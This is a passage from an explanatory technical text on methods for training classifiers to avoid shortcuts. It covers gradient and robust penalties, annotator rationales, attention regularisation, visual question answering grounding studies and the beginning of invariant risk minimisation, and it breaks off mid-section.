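Smoothing also makes the model less responsive to core features. Heo and colleagues measured this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half of each image. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. With a rival method, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, nearly 3,000 times as large, but only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. The gradient on the decoy means little unless it is compared with the gradient on the digit, and a designer who checks only whether the decoy gradient is small would prefer the first network. The two networks were about equally accurate, classifying 72.5% and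 68.1% of test digits correctly.

### Explanations that change while predictions do not

Gradients can also mislead in the other direction. Ghitu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dombrowski and colleagues, who found that slight changes to an image can drastically change a gradient-based explanation even though the prediction stays the same. To understand how this is possible, take a model whose output is 3x and subtract a tiny ripple:

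h(x) = 3x − 0.0003 sin(10,000x).

The output of h never differs from 3x by more than 0.0003, so the two models are practically the same. But the slope of h is 3 − 3cos(10,000x), which is 0 at x = 0 and almost 6 at x = 0.0003. If x is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0003 is too small for an ordinary image file to record. A heat map of the gradients would show the pixel as dark in one image and bright in another that looks identical.

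Training against such explanations is risky because it rewards any change that improves them, including changes that don't reduce the model's reliance on the patches. A ripple like this one would satisfy a gradient penalty at x = 0. Such ripples would also be consistent with Dembinsky and colleagues' finding that penalties often improve explanations much more than accuracy. Tao and Shokri add that many popular kinds of heat map fail basic checks of whether they reflect the model at all, according to 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues.

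### Penalising the change in the output

Heo and colleagues stopped using explanations and penalised the model's behaviour directly. If the masked features are irrelevant, changing them should not make the prediction worse. For each training example, they add a second loss to the usual one:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y).

Here m is the example's feature mask, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the change ε affects only the masked features. The maximum is over all changes in which no entry is larger than κ. The second term is therefore the highest loss that altering the patch within that limit can produce, and α sets its weight.

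Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest adds random noise to the masked features and averages the loss. Another changes those features in repeated small steps that increase the loss. A third uses interval bounds, which track the range of values each quantity in the network could take. If a masked pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and has a weight of −2, it contributes between −1.6 and −0.4. Carrying these ranges through all the layers gives a lower bound on the score for the correct class and upper bounds on the scores for the others, and training uses this worst-case combination. The bounds hold for every allowed change, but they become looser in larger networks.

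The result depends on κ. In the patch example, if κ is 1, the search can go from bare skin to a full patch and find the whole change in the output. If κ is 0.3, it finds a probability of at most 0.018, so the reliance remains hidden.

Large masks cause another difficulty, because noise added to many irrelevant features averages out and the model can still predict the label from them. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with one core feature, which equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K, and D irrelevant features, which each equal the label exactly. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature, the core feature gets the weight K/(D + K) and the irrelevant ones share the rest. With K = 10, the core feature gets half the weight when there are ten irrelevant features, but only 2.5% when there are 392, which is half the pixels of an MNIST image. Heo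 and colleagues therefore combined their perturbations with the gradient penalty. On their version of Decoy MNIST, neither method alone got more than 73% of the test digits right, but the combination got 97%.

After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 56% of benign lesions without patches and 80% of malignant lesions. These figures were 67% and 63% with the gradient penalty, and both were 70% with the best combination. Worst-group accuracy improved, but the networks also missed more cancers. A network that classified more lesions as benign would produce the same pattern, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that the networks relied less on the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points for the gradient penalty.

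A direct test showed that much of the reliance remained. Heo and colleagues took benign photographs with patches and replaced each patch with a skin-like colour. Accuracy on these photographs fell from about 99% to about 62% for a network trained with the search method. With interval bounds, it fell from 98.5% to 82%, and adding the gradient penalty made little difference. The standard deviations were between 10 and 17 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but none of the methods had made the patch irrelevant.

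### Penalising the gradient throughout a region

Ghitu and colleagues went back to the gradient but stopped relying on its value at a single point. Their loss for one example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where the maximum is over all changes ξ of size at most ε. The penalty is the largest gradient on the masked features anywhere in the region that one can reach by changing those features. In the patch example, starting from bare skin with ε = 0.3, the largest slope is 0.35. That is almost 400 times the slope at the training photograph, even though the output itself has moved by only 0.018. The penalty can therefore detect a steep section before the output has changed very much.

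They justify the loss with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. For a change d in the masked features,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + ½ dᵀHd,

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives and describes how the gradient itself changes. The ordinary gradient penalty reduces only the middle term. If the last term is large, the output can still change a lot, as it does in the patch example. Ghitu and colleagues argue that if the masked gradient is at most δ throughout the region, the output can change by at most δε(1 + ε/2).

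Their proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian, which is not true in general. The slope of the rippled function h never exceeds 6, but its second derivative reaches 30,000. The conclusion doesn't need this assumption, because a function cannot change by more than its steepest slope times the distance travelled. The change is therefore at most δε, which is a tighter bound.

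This maximum is also out of reach for exact computation, and the researchers used three approximations:

- Sampling tries a number of random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst result.
- Adversarial search moves step by step towards worse results. Like sampling, it can only underestimate the maximum.
- Certified bounds run interval calculations forwards through the network and then backwards through the computation of the gradient. They can only overestimate the maximum.

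As the paper defines them, all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, not how large the gradient is. That change is zero for a straight line, however steep, so the formulas do not quite match the objective.

### Results on lesions, leaves and digits

The plant photographs show leaves in a laboratory, about half of them infected with a fungal leaf spot. Ordinary networks partly relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they tested on images with the background replaced by a uniform colour. This test measures whether a network needs the background, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform on leaves in a field.

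The table gives the accuracies Ghitu and colleagues report, in percent, with the standard deviation across runs. Each cell lists the average accuracy over groups, then the accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Skin lesions | Leaves | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 ± 0.05; 51.7 ± 3.1 | 70.8 ± 1.9; 52.5 ± 10.0 | 63.9 ± 1.2; 22.4 ± 1.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 ± 0.9; 63.0 ± 4.1 | 74.5 ± 6.2; 64.8 ± 20.6 | 92.2 ± 0.7; 85.4 ± 5.9 |
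| Interval bounds on the output, with gradient penalty | 83.3 ± 1.1; 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.5 ± 1.6; 76.0 ± 5.1 | 93.1 ± 0.1; 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Robust penalty, sampling | 87.3 ± 1.8; 78.2 ± 4.5 | 67.2 ± 8.2; 66.5 ± 29.2 | 93.3 ± 0.2; 88.9 ± 1.4 |
| Robust penalty, adversarial search | 85.7 ± 1.2; 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.6 ± 2.4; 79.2 ± 5.7 | 93.5 ± 0.2; 89.5 ± 1.2 |
| Robust penalty, certified bounds | 85.4 ± 1.3; 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.7 ± 2.3; 82.3 ± 1.1 | 97.0 ± 0.1; 94.7 ± 0.4 |

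On the skin lesions, the plain gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost as much. Ghitu and colleagues measured how much that network's gradients could vary and found almost no variation on the patch or the rest of the image, so they concluded that the network had learned poorly from both. Sampling raised both worst-group and average accuracy, which is harder to do just by moving errors between groups.

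No version of the robust penalty was best on every dataset. Sampling did best on the lesions, but on the leaves its average accuracy was below that of ordinary training and its worst-group accuracy varied by 29 points between runs. Certified bounds did best on the leaves and digits, but accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers in the network.

### Missing and faulty masks

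Ghitu and colleagues also removed masks from part of the training data. On Decoy MNIST, the version with certified bounds kept its worst-group accuracy until no masks were left, and the researchers conclude that masks on 20% of the examples can be enough. The gradient penalty and other older methods lost accuracy quickly when the researchers reduced the general penalty on large weights along with the number of masks. When they kept the weight penalty at its original strength, the accuracy of the older methods hardly depended on the number of masks. This suggests that smoothing had already been suppressing the decoy, as the theory of Heo and colleagues predicts, and that the masks contributed less than the published accuracies imply.

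Wrong masks did more harm than missing ones. Enlarged masks were the worst, because they also penalised the model for using core features. Misplaced masks hurt too, especially when they were large, but masks that were too small made little difference. An annotator who is unsure where a patch ends should therefore draw the smaller outline. Masks that were too small were a problem, however, when Nauta and colleagues painted out patches. Their automatic masks sometimes missed part of a patch, so they enlarged the masks to keep the painting network from restoring the colour from the remaining pixels.

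Even a perfect mask rules out only one wrong reason. Tao and Shokri trained networks on 50 images of triangles that pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons that followed the same rule. Networks trained on labels alone got 71% right, and networks trained with the gradient penalty got 60%. Training that drew the network towards the part of the image containing the evidence reached 83%. The skin-lesion archive also has other correlations a network can use, such as ruler markings, which are more common in photographs of malignant lesions and are not covered by the patch mask. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

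### A person who corrects the explanations

A designer can mask only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed. Explanatory interactive learning makes looking for them part of training. The system selects some images and shows its prediction for each, along with the region that led to it. A person marks the regions that should not have mattered, and the system uses these marks to update the model before repeating the cycle. Schramowski and colleagues used this approach in 2020 on the plant photographs, where they had discovered that networks were using the background.

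The method works only as well as the person's corrections. Earlier research had suggested that first impressions might make these corrections worse, because people who first saw a system succeed went on to trust it too much. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 participants. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly marked what an AI system had taken for a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. There was no AI system, so the researchers could control when errors appeared.

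In the first experiment, 60% of the system's boxes were right, but some participants saw most of the errors early and others saw them late. The order hardly mattered, as participants' own boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the correct area in every group. Those who saw many errors early were slightly less inclined to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. In the second experiment, participants believed that an update had changed the system halfway through, and their average coverage afterwards was 78% whether the system had seemed good or bad before. Whether the system's box was right made more difference than the order. In the first experiment, participants covered 80% of the correct area when the box was already in the right place and 69% when they had to move it, so their feedback was worse when the system was wrong and correction was most needed.

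These participants knew what a correct explanation looked like because the instructions told them that the box should enclose the face. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such instruction. People have sometimes succeeded anyway, as with the background of the plant photographs. Nauta and colleagues also came across the ruler markings again while checking something else. They painted over random parts of photographs, looked at those where the predicted probability of cancer fell sharply, and found that the paint had covered a ruler in a few of them. These cases show that people can find unexpected shortcuts, but not how often they miss them.

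The way the system selects images may make misses more likely. According to Pesenti and colleagues, it usually selects the images the model is least certain about. In the experiments of Nauta and colleagues, the ordinary classifier was almost completely certain about benign photographs with patches, so a person reviewing the uncertain cases would rarely see a patch.

A highlighted region also shows only which part of the image the model uses, not which property of that part. Heo and colleagues noticed that lesions consistently appear at a smaller scale in photographs with patches. If a network used a lesion's apparent size as a sign that it was benign, the heat map would highlight the lesion, and a dermatologist would find nothing to correct.

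## Film reviews and picture questions: whether highlighted evidence teaches the reason

Feature masks mark what a prediction should ignore. Annotators can also highlight the evidence for a label, and after reading a text to label it, they already know roughly where that evidence is. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried this with 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would most persuade someone to see the film or, in a negative review, to avoid it. The researcher highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases per review.

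### A review with a phrase deleted

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. If x is a list with a 1 for each word that occurs in the review and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary, the score is w·x, and a score above zero means "positive". With the label y equal to 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, training looks for small weights that satisfy

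y(w·x) ≥ 1

for as many reviews as possible.

To use the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made contrast examples. A contrast example v is a copy of the review with one highlighted phrase deleted. The copy has lost some of the evidence, so the classifier should be less sure of its label. An extra constraint requires this:

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ µ,

where µ is the smallest acceptable drop in the score. The weights may violate either constraint at a price. Training minimises

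½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ + C′ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which review i misses its constraint, and ξᵢⱼ is the fraction of µ by which the copy without phrase j misses its own.

Suppose an annotator has highlighted "enchanting" in the positive review "The Paris romance was enchanting". If several good films in the training data happen to be set in Paris, either "Paris" or "enchanting" could explain the label. The table compares two sets of weights, both with zero for "the" and "was".

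| | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "romance" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "enchanting" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score of the review | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Score without "enchanting" | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Drop | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both sets of weights give the review the same score and have the same sum of squares, so ordinary training on this review alone would not favor either. If µ is 0.5, B satisfies the new constraint, but A falls short by 0.4, which is 80% of µ, and so incurs an extra penalty of 0.8 × C′.

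Because the score is a sum, the drop equals the weight of the deleted word, so the constraint requires "enchanting" to have a weight of at least 0.5. (If the word also occurred elsewhere in the review, deleting one instance would change nothing.) The constraint does not limit the weight of "Paris". Weights of 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "enchanting" would satisfy it, and only the general penalty on large weights discourages them. Ross and colleagues avoided such requirements because the right size is unknown. Zaidan and colleagues chose the µ that gave the best accuracy on held-out reviews.

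### The cost of highlighting

With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% on 200 test reviews, which removed about a third of the errors. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was still 91.7%.

In a timing study of four people, three took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to label it only, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The added time was fairly low because anyone who labels a review has to find some evidence anyway. However, the annotators could have used that time to label more reviews. If highlighting doubles the time per review, producing 800 highlighted reviews takes about as long as producing 1,600 plain ones. The highlighted reviews gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 88.5% for the plain ones, so highlighting is slightly better at that rate. The case for it is weaker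 for someone as slow as the fourth annotator.

The annotators highlighted between 5 and 11 phrases per review, and at least three quarters of each person's phrases overlapped with someone else's. Occasionally they used the same words to support opposite labels. One annotator highlighted a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive label, and another highlighted part of it as evidence for a negative one.

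Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. Deleting the highlighted phrases from the training reviews lowered accuracy, so those phrases contained much of the useful evidence. But keeping only the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy even more. The rest of a review evidently helps to predict the label, including words that no annotator would call a reason.

### Highlights in neural networks

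In a classifier that adds up word weights, a word's weight is its entire effect on the score, so constraining the weight constrains how much the classifier relies on the word. A neural network has no single number that measures this reliance, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

Attention regularisation works on transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, it updates its representation of a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and these weights are its attention. Training can push them towards the highlights by minimising

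L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â),

where ŷ is the predicted label, a contains a 1 for each highlighted token and a 0 for the others, and â contains the attention weights, usually from the last layer.

Another approach trains a network to predict the highlights as well as the label. In the version that Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, took as their starting point, one network selects tokens and a second predicts the label from the selected tokens alone. The loss is

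L = L_label(y, ŷ) + (λ/n) Σᵢ L_token(aᵢ, âᵢ),

where n is the number of tokens and âᵢ is now the first network's prediction of whether a person would highlight token i.

Rationales can also be an additional input. Carton and colleagues left the whole text visible and tagged each token as important or unimportant, so the second network could learn how much to use the tags. The tags have to come from the first network, because nobody highlights new texts when the system is in use.

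In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) used explanations of earlier examples as input. Each example in their artificial task was a sequence of 20 numbers. The first two numbers determined which pair of numbers to count, and the label was 1 if the first of the pair occurred more often than the second. Each explanation named the numbers to count and was shared by ten training examples. A network that learned to retrieve explanations from the training data and took them as input along with the new sequence got more than 95% right, while networks without explanations stayed below 65%.

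The same method brought no improvement on three datasets with human explanations. Hase and Bansal suggest that a pretrained language model may already have, or be able to infer, the information in such explanations. They also note that earlier networks learned to produce coherent explanations without improving at the task.

### Gains that depend on the task and the model

Carton and colleagues had more success, although simply training a network to reproduce the highlights did not help much. The table gives their accuracies in percent. MultiRC contains questions about short passages, FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and E-SNLI contains sentence pairs to classify by whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other.

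| Dataset | No rationales | Joint prediction, other tokens hidden | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

All the best variants tagged tokens instead of hiding them. The gain on E-SNLI was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers chose each best variant from 36 or 72 combinations of settings, so this selection may also account for part of the other gains.

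Their analysis of MultiRC helps explain why the gains are small. When they gave an already trained network only the sentences that people had highlighted, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so good highlights can help a lot. But it still failed on 26% of the examples, and it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full passage, because the highlights left out something it needed. The question in one FEVER example was whether the company Legendary Entertainment belonged to Warner Bros. The annotator had highlighted other facts about the company but not the sentence naming its real owner.

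Removing about 40% of the highlighted tokens was enough to eliminate the advantage of the highlights, while adding the same number of irrelevant tokens had much less effect. Annotators who mark evidence should therefore include words they are unsure about, whereas Ghitu and colleagues had found it safer to mask too little when marking irrelevant features.

In principle, one could measure the quality of highlights before training on them. *ERASER* (2019) put seven datasets with human rationales into one format and proposed several measures of this kind. Two common measures compare the probability that a model gives to a label before and after part of the text is gone:

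sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted part only)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted part)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a whole review, 0.85 for the highlighted phrases alone and 0.40 for the review without them. The sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means the highlighted phrases are sufficient. Comprehensiveness uses the same kind of deletion as Zaidan and colleagues did, but to measure a model after training.

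These scores can mislead because the remaining fragments look unlike anything in the training data, and a model may respond to them erratically. Training the model on such fragments first creates a different problem, since the choice of highlighted words can reveal the label. On E-SNLI, this training raised accuracy on the highlighted words alone to nearly 100%. Carton and colleagues attribute this to annotators having had different highlighting instructions for each label.

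Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency predicts how much a model gains from rationales. They divided six datasets into 14 task versions and trained four models with and without attention regularisation. The tasks included detecting hate speech, recognising arguments and finding names. The models had 110 to 160 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

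Average scores rose in 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, but many of these gains were not consistent across training runs. By the researchers' own test, 83% of these gains were consistent for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo, or about 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Even that number is uncertain, because each combination had three runs.

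The largest benefit they single out was for BERT in recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data. Its F1 score rose by 14% on these topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. One would expect this if the highlights had led the model to rely less on topic words and more on the form of an argument. However, none of the other three models improved consistently on the unfamiliar topics, and sufficiency did not reliably predict where rationales would help.

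### Questions about pictures

An improvement after training on highlights doesn't prove that what was highlighted caused it. The clearest test of this comes from visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about a picture, such as "What sport is this?" Networks often answer from the question alone. In one training set, the answer to about 40% of the questions that began with "what sport" was "tennis", so a network could do quite well on them by always answering "tennis".

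Researchers built the VQA-CP dataset to expose this shortcut. The most common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test data, so a network that has memorised the common training answers does badly on the test data. Two methods then used human annotations to make networks rely on the picture.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used data from people who had sharpened the parts of blurred pictures that they needed to answer a question. These data covered about 6% of the examples. The network divided each picture into regions, and the researchers measured a region's importance by the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. Their method, HINT, penalises every pair of regions that the network and the people rank differently. If people found a banana more important than a table, but the network's importance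 scores are 0.1 for the banana and 0.4 for the table, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking penalty to the network's attention instead left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can disregard the picture even when the attention is on the right region. They checked this by hiding regions one at a time and measuring how much the score of the predicted answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention.

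Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that networks could be sensitive to the right region and still give a wrong answer. One network answered "hot dog" to a question about a man eating a banana, although its score for "hot dog" depended mainly on the banana. Their method, SCR, strengthens an important object's influence on the correct answer, then reduces that object's influence on any wrong answers that the network ranks higher. Accuracy reached 49.5% with written explanations from people, 49.1% with the data from blurred pictures, and 48.5% when a program selected objects named in the question or answer. The human explanations therefore added at most one percentage point over the program's selections.

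### Replacing the highlights with noise

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with highlights that contained no useful guidance. In one version they reversed people's importance scores, so a score of 0.9 became 0.1. In another they gave each region a fixed random score, and in a third they drew new random scores in every pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy on VQA-CP in percent, averaged over five runs. The same network without any highlights scored 40.1%.

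| Highlights | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Statistical tests found no difference between the versions of either method. Networks trained with human highlights and those trained with reversed or random ones were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions. The content of the highlights therefore had no visible effect on accuracy, even though the methods gained eight or nine points over the baseline.

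Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra losses helped because they disrupted what the network had learned about common answers. When the highlights came from people, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On a version of the data where the common answers are the same in training and test, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a slight improvement on that version, but they had continued training on all the examples, including those without highlights.

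If disturbance is enough, the highlights should be unnecessary. Shrestha and colleagues therefore used a loss without any:

L = ℓ(p, correct answers) + ℓ(p, 0).

Here p contains the network's scores for all possible answers, and the second term pulls every score towards zero, including those of correct answers. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy, compared with 48.2% when it was applied to all of them.

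It is less clear exactly how this helps. If an answer is correct with probability q, the score that minimises the sum of the two terms is q/2. Halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the benefit must come from how the loss changes the course of training. The result against the highlights does not depend on this explanation, because the random versions are enough to establish it.

Human highlights did affect the gradients. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a correct answer depended most on a region outside the three that people had found most relevant. This happened for 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR, less often than with reversed or random highlights. The annotations brought the networks' apparent reasons somewhat closer to people's but did not make the answers more accurate.

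The failure was specific to these methods. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found that highlights could improve accuracy when training used them in more ways. Besides aligning the gradients, they trained the network to answer correctly when given only the important regions and to spread its probability evenly over all answers when given only the unimportant ones. They also penalised gradients on unimportant regions. On pictures of computer-generated objects, this raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods and baselines when the distribution of answers had changed. Random highlights did not produce this improvement, so it depended on which regions were highlighted.

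Ying and colleagues also examined when human-like explanations accompany correct answers. They distinguished plausible explanations, which agree with people's highlights, from faithful ones, which reflect what the network uses. Predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

### Whether guided classifiers use the highlighted words

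Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for plausible but unfaithful explanations in text classifiers. They trained a transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using highlights to guide its attention in the top layer. Then they estimated the importance of each word with methods they had not used in training.

The table shows how well two importance measures agree with people's highlights. Agreement is the percent chance that a measure ranks a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one, so guessing gives 50. DecompX follows each word's contribution through every layer of the network. The last two columns give F1 scores in percent, first on reviews from the training source and then averaged over four other sources. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

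| Training | Agreement, top-layer attention | Agreement, DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention guided | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention guided, strict limit | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Attention in all layers guided, strict limit | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |

Guiding the top layer more than doubled the agreement of its attention with the highlights, but the DecompX result and most of the other measures hardly changed. This is probably because information moves between words in the lower layers. In "The Paris romance was enchanting", a lower layer can copy information about "Paris" into the representation of "enchanting". The top layer can then put all its attention on "enchanting" while the prediction still depends on "Paris".

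F1 on other sources still rose slightly, mainly because fewer runs did badly. On one set of long reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Someone who saw only the better attention maps and scores would conclude that one had caused the other.

To force a real change, Ferreira and colleagues set a strict limit on how far the importance scores could differ from the highlights. With top-layer attention, the network still met the limit without much change elsewhere. When they applied the limit to a score that combines attention from all layers, agreement with the highlights rose on every measure they tried, so the network probably relied more on the highlighted words. But its F1 fell by about three points on the training source and two on the others.

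This fits what Zaidan and colleagues found when they trained on highlighted phrases alone. If the remaining words also help to predict the label, a network that must largely ignore them loses information. Annotators highlight enough to justify a label, but they are not told to highlight everything relevant to it. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one model on one task, so a looser limit or more complete highlights might give a better result elsewhere.

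### Two networks with known reasons

Comparing several importance measures is safer than trusting one, but all of them could be wrong. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *GridVQA-X* by building networks whose reasons they already knew. Their pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" In one dataset, some blue pentagons are not left of the circle, so a network has to use the positions. In the other, every blue pentagon is left of the circle, so counting all of them always gives the right answer.

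The researchers trained the same kind of network on each dataset. The network trained on the second dataset answered all of that dataset's questions correctly but only 49% of the questions in the first. Its errors matched the shortcut. It still correctly answered every question that did not involve position, but only 8% of those that combined colour, shape and two positional conditions.

Both networks had first learned to locate the objects named in a question, with boxes around those objects as annotations. This form of highlighting didn't prevent the shortcut. A box around each blue pentagon shows where the pentagons are, but it doesn't require a network to compare their positions with the red circle's. When the labels never require that comparison either, a network can learn to use the right objects without making it.

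Standard explanation methods did not reveal which network used the shortcut. Belsare and colleagues measured how much of the importance in each heat map fell on the objects that determine the correct answer. With MultiViz, the share was about 44% for both networks. With MultiSHAP, it was 62% for the network that used positions and 69% for the one that used the shortcut, so a designer relying on this measure would have chosen the wrong network.

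A gain in accuracy after training on highlights shows that the new training procedure works better on that test. To credit the highlights, one must also show, as Ying and colleagues did, that random highlights do not produce the same gain. This still does not show how the network uses the highlighted parts. Ying and colleagues could not settle that with the usual tests for right reasons, such as hiding unimportant regions, because on data like those in training, these tests predicted accuracy under a changed distribution no better than ordinary accuracy did. Belsare and colleagues could identify the shortcut because they had pictures for which the shortcut and the intended rule gave different answers. For film reviews, the equivalent is a review rewritten so that its opinion changes and little else does.

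## Coloured digits: learning what stays the same across environments

Masks and highlights require somebody to mark the parts of an input that matter or don't. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels, only requires the designer to say which environment each example came from, such as a particular hospital, country or year.

Dataset designers often know which environment each example came from but discard that information. The digits in MNIST came from different writers working under different conditions, but the dataset's makers shuffled them to give the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. Shuffling hides which patterns hold for every writer. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. In the pooled data, "cow" and "green" are correlated. If the two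 batches are kept separate, a learner can detect that the correlation varies, which is a reason to distrust it.

### Three variables, two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a number Y to predict:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. For example, X₁ could be the dose of a poison, Y the damage to an organ, and X₂ the result of a blood test that measures the damage. The variance σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second.

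Least-squares regression finds the weights that minim <br>ise the average squared error. For a single input X with mean zero, the best weight is E[XY]/E[X²], where E is the average. For X₁ this is σ²/σ² = 1. Y has variance 2σ² and X₂ has variance 2σ² + 1, so the weight for X₂ is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which is 20/21 in the first environment and 40/41 in the second.

| Inputs used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
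|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments, but its errors are by far the largest. ERM on the pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on the blood test, with weights of 0.06 for X₁ and 0.94 for X₂.

If the testing machine breaks in a third environment, with σ² = 10, and always reads 100, the mean squared error of the ERM predictor rises to about 8,800, while the error of the X₁ predictor stays at 10. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst error over all the environments that could arise, including those where something sets X₂ to an arbitrary value. Only the predictor that gives X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of 0 has a finite worst error.

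Two older remedies don't find it. One is to minimise the error in the worst training environment instead of the average error. This amounts to averaging the environments in different proportions, and any such average still gives X₂ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. The other, common in domain adaptation, is to look for features with the same distribution in every environment. That would rule out X₁, because the doses vary more in the second environment than in the first.

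### What has to stay the same

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (w is called a classifier even when the prediction is a number.) Let Rᵉ(f) be the average loss of the predictor f in environment e, and let w∘Φ mean "apply Φ, then w". Φ gives an invariant predictor if a single w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment.

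With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the features. The definition then requires that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

be the same in every environment, for each feature value h that occurs in all of them. If Φ extracted the colour of the ground, the share of cows among the green pictures would have to be the same in both countries.

In the example with the poison, X₁ satisfies the definition with w = 1. X₂ doesn't, because the best weight changes from 0.952 to 0.976. However, a representation that ignores the input also satisfies it, since the average of Y is zero in both environments. The learner therefore has to look for accuracy as well as invariance:

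minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

This is a two-level problem, because checking each constraint requires another minimisation, whose solution changes with Φ. It is very hard to solve directly for a neural network.

### A multiplier fixed at 1

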